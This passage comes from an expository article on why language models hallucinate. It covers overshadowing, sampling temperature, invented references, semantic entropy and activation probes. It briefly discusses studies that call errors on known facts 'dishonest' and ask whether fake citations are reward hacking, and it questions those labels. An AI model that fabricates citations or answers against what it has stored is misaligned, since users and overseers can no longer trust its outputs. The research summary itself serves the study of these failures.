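The theorem's singleton rate estimates how many facts are missing from the training text. Models also make errors about facts that the text contains, especially facts that appear in it rarely. Each mention changes the model's parameters only slightly, and training on other text can partly undo the change. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answered factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer.

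*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, GPT-4.1, when asked to recommend computer science papers. Outsiders can't count how often a paper appears in GPT-4.1's training text, so the study used its citation count as a substitute. The model had to return its references in a fixed data format without explanations, which effectively prevented it from answering "I don't know".

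The references GPT-4.1 generated were much more accurate for highly cited papers. For papers with more than about 1,000 citations, it reproduced the bibliographic details almost word for word. It did worse in research areas with a shorter history of publication.

The threshold of 1,000 citations is only a rough guide. It comes from one model and one discipline, and a paper with 1,000 citations may appear in the training text many more times, or fewer if much of the citing literature is behind paywalls. The study also shows only a correlation, and highly cited papers may be easier to recall for other reasons, such as having well-known authors. Forbidding the model to decline must also have raised the number of errors, since it had to produce something even when it had little relevant information.

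Fixing these errors takes more text about the obscure papers, or a way for the model to look them up. Deleting false pages wouldn't help, because the existing text about those papers is true.

### When a common association displaces the right answer

A model can also get a fact wrong because its training text mentions something similar much more often. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures: How does Inductive Bias Influence Scaling". The right answer was Yi Tay, but the model named Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper about scaling laws.

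Suppose the training text has 100 true passages that connect a paper on "scaling laws" with Kaplan, and four true passages that connect another paper, whose longer title includes the same words, with Tay. When asked who wrote the second paper, a model that uses the whole title should answer "Tay". If the model responds only to the words "scaling laws", its best estimate is "Kaplan", with a probability of 100/104, or 96 per cent. That answer is false even though all 104 passages are true.

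Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing. They measure it with a relative hallucination rate, R. In the example, it would be

R = p(Kaplan | Tay's title) ÷ p(Kaplan | Kaplan's title)

The numerator is how often a model gives the common answer where that answer is wrong, and the denominator is how often it gives the common answer where that answer is right. Dividing by the denominator adjusts for models that haven't learned the common answer properly either.

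They propose that R depends on three quantities:

- Relative popularity, P, is the number of training statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. In the example it is 100/4, or 25.
- Relative length, L, compares the length of the prompt with the length of the part that distinguishes the rare fact. One model named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "Singer" was one of the seven tokens that Zhang and colleagues counted in that prompt, so L was 7.
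- Model size, S, is the number of parameters.

According to their law, R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity when the other two stay fixed. For popularity, the formula is

R = α × log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Going from 5:1 to 50:1 therefore raises R by as much as going from 10:1 to 100:1, because P is multiplied by ten both times.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built training sentences from randomly chosen tokens so that they could count every statement. Some sentences shared most of their tokens but had different endings. They trained models on text with popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The results followed the proposed line for popularity, and separate experiments gave similar lines for length and size.

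They next used the lines to predict errors in models that they trained further on invented facts in ordinary English. One set of statements placed five different events in Dubai and a sixth, the company Majorette moving its headquarters, in Istanbul. Models trained on such sets tended to give the common location whatever the event. Across the tasks, the predictions had an average relative error of 8.0 per cent. For a true rate of 50 per cent, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 46 or 54 per cent.

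That is quite accurate for a rule learned from meaningless tokens. But the law can only hold over a limited range, because a logarithm rises without limit and a probability can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues also say that nobody can yet measure the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely, so the law can't predict how often a commercial chatbot will confuse two authors.

The Kaplan example fits the law's claim about popularity better than its claim about length. "Who is the author for the paper named Scaling Laws" has ten words, and the rest of Tay's title has nine, so L is only about 2 if we count words. A test on GPT-4o shows the possible effect of length more clearly. When asked a short question about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, the model gave the cat a 0 per cent chance of being alive. When a longer prompt described the contents of the box in detail, including a dead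 cat, the model answered 50 per cent, as in the original thought experiment. This is only a single example, and one could equally call it a failure of reasoning.

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether a model is ignoring part of a question by removing that part. If the model's probabilities hardly change, the removed part had little influence on the answer.

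Zhang and colleagues turned the test into a way of correcting answers. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the model Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The method divides each name's probability with the word "African" in the question by its probability without the word, and the logarithm of the result is the name's score. Suppose Bengio has a probability of 0.30 with the word and 0.33 without it, while another researcher has 0.04 with it and 0.004 without it. Bengio scores ln(0.30/0.33), or −0.10, and the other researcher scores ln(0.04/0.004), or 2.30, so the method picks the other researcher.

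This method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat on questions about the dates of invented events from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent without further training. The model must therefore have already contained many of the right dates, but other dates displaced them. It still answered about a third of the questions wrongly, and the method slightly lowered its scores on two of five general tests.

### Tracing errors back to the training text

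For an error in a real model, we would like to know which of these faults was responsible. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, approached this by searching training text for the facts involved. They gave 14 models a set of 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks, checked the answers automatically, and sorted some of the errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text.
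- Type B: a false version was in the training text, or a true statement that the model took out of context.
- Type C: neither was there.

Training text may include both news articles that correctly say Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya.

The checks differed from task to task, so the results are not directly comparable.

| Task | What the researchers looked for | Result |
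|---|---|---|
| Write a Python program | Invented package names in training text | Found 38 to 72 per cent of them, depending on the model |
| Say whether a senator from a given state attended a given college | The senator's real college in training text | Often present |
| Describe a meeting between two people who could not have met | Both names in one training document | Rarely present |
| Simplify a text | Invented terms in training text | Found 65 per cent of the 49 terms they could check |
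| Summarise a news article | Whether the error misused the article or added something | 83 per cent misused it, 17 per cent added something |

The package names, which look like copied errors, were often correct where they originally appeared. Ravichander and colleagues found names that referred to a file inside someone's own project, a function within a larger package, or a program in another language. Some packages are also listed in the official index under a different name from the one used in code. The test therefore counted some working code as hallucinated, including "rest_framework", which programmers import after installing the package listed as "djangorestframework".

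The percentages for packages also depend on which text the researchers searched. OLMo was the only one of the eight models in this part of the study whose training data was public. Its share was the lowest, at 38 per cent (28 of 73 names). For the Llama and GPT models, the researchers searched public collections that resemble the likely training data. The highest share, 72 per cent, was for Llama-3-70B and is based on only 29 names.

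The senator questions produced mostly type A errors. The correct answer to all of them was "no", but the models often claimed that some senator fitted the description. For the Llama models, the text that the researchers searched commonly included the senator's real college, so a gap in the text can't explain most of these errors. Overshadowing could explain them, but the models may also have been biased toward answering "yes".

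One prompt was about a supposedly famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The training text rarely mentioned both men in the same document, so the models probably made up a story to fit the prompt rather than copying a false one.

Summaries are different because the model is given an article containing the relevant facts. Most of the errors came from mishandling that article, and better training text might not fix that kind of error. OLMo made 11 of the 17 errors that added outside material. In a separate sample of OLMo's errors, the researchers searched ten relevant training documents for each added fact and found no support for any of these facts.

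Finding a phrase in the training text does not prove that it caused the error. The 65 per cent figure for simplified texts is especially weak evidence, because most ordinary terms appear somewhere in a collection that large. Ravichander and colleagues say that establishing the cause would require studying the effect of adding or removing particular examples, as Alber and colleagues did with medical text.

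Ravichander and colleagues also found that larger Llama models made fewer errors on four of six tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing increased with size. Both can be true, because a larger model may get many more facts right and still be more likely to replace a rare fact with a similar common one.

The three chatbots' false expansions of PGGB would be type A errors if their training text included the paper about the PanGenome Graph Builder, and probably type C if it didn't. Outsiders can't search the text to find out.

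### The puzzle of invented references

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and dated it to 2005. ChatGPT and Llama gave two other titles, dated 2002 and 2007. All three titles and dates were wrong; he finished the dissertation in 2001.

The theorem about rare facts does not easily explain invented references. Publications usually come up in many places, such as CVs and other papers, so their singleton rate should be low and the theorem gives little reason to expect many errors. Yet chatbots became notorious for inventing references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) still found rates of invented references across ten models ranging from 11.4 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, although some of the newest models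 rarely invent them.

This does not contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be how a neural network stores information. A database of titles built from the training text would be more reliable because it keeps an exact copy of each title. A network has no separate entry for each title, so it has to reconstruct the title from parameters it also uses for everything else.

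They connect this to a general result about poor models. Take every classifier that one could build from a particular design of language model by choosing its parameters and threshold, and let opt be the lowest misclassification rate among them. For questions with C possible answers, exactly one of them right, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases it predicts the next word from only "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability, q. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in the second, which averages to ½ whatever q is. The formula gives the same result, with C = 2 and opt = ½. More training text would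 not help, because the design can't use "She" or "He" to make this prediction.

Modern networks don't have this limitation, and GPT-4.1's almost perfect recall of famous papers shows that a network can store references. But a network may be able to represent a fact and still store it badly. GPT-4.1 was this reliable only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations, whereas a database can store a title after one entry.

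The errors within references also point to storage. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) checked each part of the references that several open models generated. Author names were the least accurate, followed by the journal or conference, while titles and years were the most accurate. This order held for every model and number of references requested, and citation style had almost no effect. A full reference contains all these parts, so the training text should mention them about equally often, and the number of mentions can't easily explain why some parts are so much harder than others.

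Some parts of a citation are easier to get right than others. A year has only a few plausible values, while an author list may contain many names. If a model gets each of seven names right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right only about 70 per cent of the time.

Other causes probably contribute alongside poor storage. The confusion of Tay with Kaplan shows that a model can replace an obscure author with a famous one, which may partly explain why models do so badly on author lists. Some requests also leave a model little to retrieve. HALoGEN included prompts requesting references to support false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. GPT-4 supplied references for 48 per cent of these prompts, and about a third of those references did not exist. The theorem concerns questions that have a right answer, so we can infer little about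 such requests from a low singleton rate for real papers.

How freely a model offers references matters too. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest hallucination rates in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, but they also gave the fewest references, 3,555 and 3,293. Each of the other eight models gave at least 5,393 in response to the same prompts. The two models may have stored references better, or they may have left out the ones that were likely to be wrong.

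Researchers could test whether poor storage or overshadowing causes the errors by comparing two groups of papers that the training text mentions equally often, one with titles similar to those of famous papers and one without. If poor storage is the only cause, models should do equally badly on both groups.

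## How much is due to random sampling?

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a random draw decided which date appeared each time. Turning off the randomness, as people often recommend when accuracy matters, would have made the model repeat a single date, but probably still a wrong one.

### How the program picks a token

Temperature, T, changes the model's probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

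p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, which is what "temperature 0" means in practice.

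Greedy decoding tends to make text repetitive. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model used greedy decoding to continue a sentence about lung cancer. The model wrote that the American Cancer Society expected more than 228,000 diagnoses that year, then kept repeating that sentence.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, keeps some randomness but rules out the least likely tokens. The program takes the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from those. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for" has four continuations with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. With p = 0.9, the program keeps the first three, which add up to 0.92, and drops the fourth, "that". The probability of "all" then rises from 0.44 to 0.44/0.92, or about 0.48.

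### When the draw is at fault

Suppose a question has three possible answers, each one token long. The model gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and the two false ones 0.3 and 0.2. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these numbers, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38. Dividing by that sum gives the true answer a probability of about 0.66. Greedy decoding would always produce the true answer, so every error on this question comes from random sampling.

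Suppose the model gives one false answer a probability of 0.5, the true answer 0.3, and another false answer 0.2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of a true answer from 0.3 to 0.09/0.38, or about 0.24, and greedy decoding always gives a false answer.

| Temperature | Chance of a true answer if the truth has 0.5 | Chance of a true answer if the truth has 0.3 and a falsehood 0.5 |
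|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues give a likely example of the second case in their preprint. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. If the model had even a 30 per cent chance of giving the right answer, 1, it would miss ten times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time.

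Temperature makes no difference if a model gives 365 dates exactly equal probabilities, because equal numbers stay equal when we raise them to the same power. In practice one date will be slightly more probable than the rest, and greedy decoding will give that date every time. The user then no longer sees the answers change, which was the only visible sign that the model lacked the information.

Over many questions, the effect of random sampling depends on how often the model's most probable answer is true. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions, and on each it assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three candidate answers. The first candidate is right on 50 questions, the second on 30 and the third on 20. Greedy decoding gets 50 right, while sampling at temperature 1 gets (50 × 0.5) + (30 × 0.3) + (20 × 0.2), or 38. Sampling therefore accounts for 12 of the 62 errors,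 and the other 50 would remain with greedy decoding.

With longer answers, greedy decoding can also miss the answer that is most probable overall. Suppose a model has to name the author of Yi Tay's paper on scaling laws, and its first token is "Kaplan" with probability 0.4, "Yi" with probability 0.35 or "Tay" with probability 0.25. Greedy decoding picks "Kaplan", although the two tokens that start the right answer have a combined probability of 0.6. Something like this may explain a case in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), where a model's answer at temperature 0.1 was wrong but its answers at temperature 1 were right.

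### What happens when researchers change the temperature

The strongest evidence that random sampling contributes to hallucination comes from the older study by Lee and colleagues. They gave base models the openings of texts and checked the names in the continuations against the relevant Wikipedia article. For the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, 33.3 per cent of the names were missing from the article under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. Greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, reduced this by more than a third, to 20.9 per cent.

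Many of the remaining errors look like confusions between similar facts. For example, the model wrote that the film *The Best of Me* was based on a novel by Gayle Forman. Nicholas Sparks wrote the novel, and Forman is an American novelist who writes similar books.

Lee and colleagues suspected that a random choice does more harm late in a sentence than early. "Samuel Witwer's father is" commits the model to nothing, but the next few words can make the sentence false. They therefore let the nucleus shrink with each token and reset it at the start of each sentence:

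p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the nucleus shrinks, and ω is a floor. With p and λ both at 0.9, the third token's nucleus is 0.73. These settings and a floor of 0.3 lowered the error rate of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. Greedy decoding reached 39.9 per cent, but produced over four times as much repetition.

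Random sampling may cause fewer errors in current assistants, because post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. They can still get facts wrong at high temperatures that they get right at lower ones. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) tested five post-trained models at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, asking each question ten times per setting. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and in some cases the smaller Llama models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy. Answers that were people's names were more easily disrupted than numbers, perhaps because a name takes more tokens and so gives more chances to sample a wrong one.

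However, Fastowski and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0. All their questions therefore belong to the first case in the table, where more randomness can only reduce accuracy. The experiment shows that a high temperature can make a model get a fact wrong even though it has learned it, but we can't use it to estimate what share of ordinary errors random sampling causes.

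To measure the effect of random sampling, we need tests that include the questions a model gets wrong. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A complete answer gives both versions and nothing false. When they ran four models at temperatures 0 and 1, the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points.

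The largest change in the share of failed answers was a drop from 24.4 per cent at temperature 1 to 23.0 per cent at temperature 0. Even there, removing the randomness prevented only about 6 per cent of failures. "Failed" includes replies of "I don't know", so these are not hallucination rates, but such small changes make a large effect of sampling unlikely. Fan and colleagues also found hallucination rates on HalluHard largely stable across temperatures.

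In a much larger experiment, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models on artificial documents. Some questions were about people or things that the documents never mention, so any specific answer was invented. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of the combinations, but one of the three higher temperatures gave the lowest rate of invention in 53 per cent.

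Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase hallucination for most models. But the study compared 0 with three higher temperatures, so if temperature made no difference, 0 would come first only about a quarter of the time. It came first 47 per cent of the time, which if anything favours it. The differences were also small. With the shortest documents, a model's best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points in overall accuracy, whereas the best and worst models differed by 72. The clearer argument against temperature 0 is that, with long documents, it made some models far more likely to get stuck writing endlessly.

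Resampling known errors tests the role of chance more directly. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, took 1,000 wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95 and sampled ten new answers to each question. At temperature 0.7, the two models repeated the same error 68 and 72 per cent of the time and were right only 7 and 6 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, they repeated it 44 and 50 per cent of the time but were right only 12 and 11 per cent of the time, so many of the answers that differed from the original error were still not right.

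These errors were selected for their high probability, so one would expect them to persist. The exact figures also need some caution, because Huang and colleagues report 52.3 per cent accuracy for the base version of Mistral-7B over two sets of questions combined, but 28.5 and 45.1 per cent on the sets separately. A combined accuracy can't be higher than both of the separate ones.

The newer studies give little evidence that randomness is a main cause of hallucination at ordinary temperatures. Randomness probably mattered more for the base models of 2022, and it still matters at temperatures well above 1.

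### How one wrong word leads to more

Each token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so an early mistake can lead to others. Researchers call this snowballing, an idea Kalai and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Zhang and others (not the group that studied overshadowing). For example, the right answer to the HALoGEN questions about senators was always "no". A reply that began with "Yes" would naturally continue with a senator's name, which would be another error.

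Random sampling can pick a wrong first word, but so can greedy decoding if the wrong word is the most probable. The model may then add a false explanation that it would not have produced after a better start.

The same thing can happen over a whole conversation. Fan and colleagues think this is why hallucination rates rose in later replies on the HalluHard tasks that require citations. *MedBench v5* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three medical models that handle images and text. When the test left out, contradicted or delayed some of the evidence, the models made new unsupported claims about as often as before, but they more often kept earlier ones and used them in later diagnoses.

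A popular argument goes further and holds that long answers are almost bound to fail. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

By 1,000 tokens, the chance of an error is over 99.99 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token has the same risk of error, whatever came before it, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

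The risk of sampling a wrong token varies widely from token to token. After "Charles", in an answer about *The Origin of Species*, the model will almost certainly produce "Darwin". If only ten tokens in a 200-token answer determine whether a fact is right, each with a 1 per cent risk of error, and the rest carry no risk, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent.

Errors also come in clusters. Suppose 100 answers of 200 tokens each contain 200 wrong tokens in total, which is 1 per cent. If the wrong tokens fall independently, about 87 of the answers will contain at least one. If they come in runs of 20, because each first mistake leads to 19 more, there are only ten runs, so at most ten answers contain an error. For a given number of wrong tokens, snowballing therefore concentrates the errors in fewer answers.

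A model can also correct itself, for example by writing a draft, finding that two statements conflict and revising one before it gives its final answer. How often this works depends on the model and the task, so no single error rate per token can predict how reliable a long answer will be.

A longer answer does have more chances to contain an error. Even at the GPT-5 models' low error rate of about 1 per cent on LongFact, an answer with 50 claims would contain at least one error about 40 per cent of the time if errors were independent. The same would be true under greedy decoding.

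### What disagreement between answers reveals

Random sampling is also useful to people outside the lab. They can ask a model the same question several times and get some idea of how it spreads its probability across possible answers, as with DeepSeek-V3's three dates.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal applied to hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the answers disagree in meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The program first samples several answers at a temperature above 0. It then compares them in pairs, usually with another language model, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, p_i is the share of answers in group i:

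H = −Σ p_i × ln p_i

Three different birthdays form three groups of one, so H is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. If seven of ten answers give one date, two give a second and one gives a third, H is 0.80. If all ten mean the same thing, H is 0. A user or a program can treat answers with high entropy as suspect.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested the method on four models with trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 answers to each question at temperature 0.5 and separated the errors that stayed the same in every sample from those that varied. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

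Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 when the errors varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when the model repeated its error every time. The lower scores are expected, because an error that never changes has about the lowest entropy possible, and a correct answer can at best match it. The scores below 0.5 mean that the method rated some correct answers as more suspect than these errors.

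Some repeated errors come from misreading the question. One model in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* was asked to divide a third by a half, which gives two-thirds. It divided 3 by 0.5 instead and kept answering 6, with a semantic entropy of 0.

The method can also raise false alarms. "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right answers to where the Obamas met, but the method would probably count them as a disagreement because neither alone implies the other.

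Raising the temperature makes a model's answers disagree more, but the added disagreement doesn't necessarily help identify wrong answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. At higher settings, fewer questions produced a single group of answers, but the method did not become consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) studied errors that models make with certainty despite knowing the answer. When it measured certainty by entropy, it found more of these errors at temperature 0.5 than at 1. An entropy of 0 is therefore less informative when the temperature is low.

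This weakness may matter more in larger models. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. If this trend continues, checking for disagreement between samples will catch a shrinking share of errors.

Comparing answers from different models can reveal errors that asking the same model again does not. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each expanded the abbreviation PGGB differently, so anyone who compared their answers would have had good reason to doubt all three.

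## Does the model know that its answer is wrong?

When a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, a measure of disagreement such as semantic entropy can't show why. The model may never have learned the right answer, or it may have learned it and failed to retrieve it. It may also give the wrong answer even though something in its computation marks that answer as false. People who ask whether a chatbot "knew" it was wrong usually mean this last possibility, which is the hardest to establish.

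The paraphrase test of Kim and colleagues helps separate the first two cases. If some rewording of the PGGB question produces the right name, the model had learned the name but failed to retrieve it. If neither rewording the question nor changing the model's internal state produces the name, the model probably never learned it. To show that the model represented its false expansion as false, we would need a signal, measured while the model was giving that answer, that distinguishes false answers from true ones. The signal would also have to reflect more than how obscure the question is.

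### Errors on facts the model can state

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of general-knowledge questions to separate ignorance from failed retrieval. Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. The study counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right all six times and as ignorant of it if it was never right. Few questions fell in between. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that on TriviaQA, one of the two sets, the models were right all six times on about two-thirds of the questions, never right on about 30 per cent, and inconsistent on less than 4 per cent.

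The researchers then repeated the questions whose answers a model knew, this time after a different prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox. With instructions like this, the models got 4 to 12 per cent of the known facts wrong. With a prompt containing three sample questions with false answers, they got 11 to 24 per cent wrong.

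Adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors on known facts, but at most about 3 per cent of the errors on unknown facts, where the models usually had no right answer to recover. Some of the recovery on known facts is unsurprising, because the models had answered those questions correctly six times out of six under a neutral prompt, so almost any new wording might have brought back some of the right answers.

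*HACK* checks the distinction in a second way, by changing the numbers inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for right answers (F) and for wrong answers (H), and added the difference to the activations E while the model was answering:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here α sets the strength of the push. This technique, called steering, gives the model no facts about the question, so it should help only if the model has already stored the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known facts and 5 to 7 per cent of those on unknown facts. The corrections on unknown facts probably occurred because the six attempts had missed some of the model's knowledge, or because steering produced a few lucky guesses. Steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected,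 so its failure on any single question is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it knows the right one. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9 and 43 per cent of these errors counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

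These errors also tended to recur on the same questions. When Mistral-7B answered the second question set under two different prompts, its high-probability errors overlapped by 41 per cent on average, compared with 14 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. Post-training seems to make the problem worse. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that about a fifth of the base model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A model with 27 billion parameters was about as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, but all of these models are small by current standards.

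*HACK* calls errors on known facts "dishonest", following a 2021 distinction by Evans and others between contradicting one's beliefs and simply being wrong. That label goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that Llama had stored "polar bear", but not that the right answer, or any signal against the wrong one, was active when the model wrote "Arctic fox".

### Asking the model, and looking inside it

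The simplest way to test whether a model knows that its answer is wrong is to ask it. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own answers, asked whether each was true or false, and took the probability of "True" as the model's rating of the answer. They found these ratings fairly well calibrated, which suggested that models have some information about their own reliability. But the same process produces both the answer and the rating, so the rating may repeat the answer's mistake.

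A probe avoids asking. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using answers they have already marked right or wrong. A linear probe multiplies the activations h by learned weights w and adds a constant:

score = w · h + b

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well activations reveal a wrong answer depends a good deal on which token they are read from. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", they used the activations at "Hartford" rather than at the last token, which most earlier work would have used. The table gives their results on TriviaQA for two post-trained models. As in the test of semantic entropy, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

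| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model rates its own answer as true or false | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Lowest score the model gave to any token in the answer itself | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the answer did best, so the activations contain information about correctness that the self-rating does not reflect. However, the probe at the end of the question also beat the self-rating, before the model had written anything.

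### A false answer or a hard question?

A probe that reads only the question may be detecting that the question is hard or that a name in it is rare. It can't be detecting a false answer, because the model hasn't answered yet. *No Answer Needed* (2025) also predicts correctness from activations before the answer begins. A probe that reads finished answers could rely on much the same information.

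One way to rule out question difficulty as the explanation is to compare several answers to the same question, since the question is equally hard for all of them. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe pick one. On some questions, Mistral gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right answer at least once. On questions like these, the probe's choices raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points. Difficulty can't explain this gain, which is good evidence that activations can indicate the right answer even when the model rarely gives it, although it doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes.

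*Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) found a similar pattern. Within a question, some activations were consistently higher for the true answer than for the false one, and others were consistently lower. But their overall level varied between questions, so a fixed cut-off would misclassify many answers even where the activations ranked the two answers correctly.

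*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares a probe for invented citations with a probe for difficulty. On 1,461 citations from obscure or unanswerable questions, the invented-citation probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe scored 0.530. The gap is large, but the measure of difficulty was crude, with only five levels, because it came from four attempts per question.

The same study also shows that a probe can fail when moved from one task to another. A truthfulness probe that had scored 0.947 on a standard benchmark scored 0.434 on citations, which is worse than guessing. Orgad and colleagues had also found weak transfer among their ten datasets. Their probes worked to some extent on new datasets, but rarely better than the model's token scores alone, except where two tasks needed similar skills. In a master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers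 of LLMs* (2025), Preiß also found poor transfer across three benchmarks. Transfer is better for plain statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes carried over to statements joined by "and" or "or".

Probes may transfer badly because they learn shortcuts, such as the typical length of a wrong answer in one dataset. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to block these shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to detect whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not do this from the answer alone or the word alone.

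After training only on TriviaQA, these probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third. The lowest score, 0.57, is not much better than guessing. The probes beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons, but the models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

The design doesn't block every shortcut, because a probe can still combine a feature of the answer, such as its length, with the word "True" or "False". Suppose 80 per cent of long answers are wrong and 80 per cent of short ones are right. A probe that accepts "False" after long answers and "True" after short ones will be right 80 per cent of the time, without any information about truth. Difficulty or a rare name could be used in the same way. The probes that usually did best in the study were small neural networks, which can learn such combinations more easily than a simple linear probe can.

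### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

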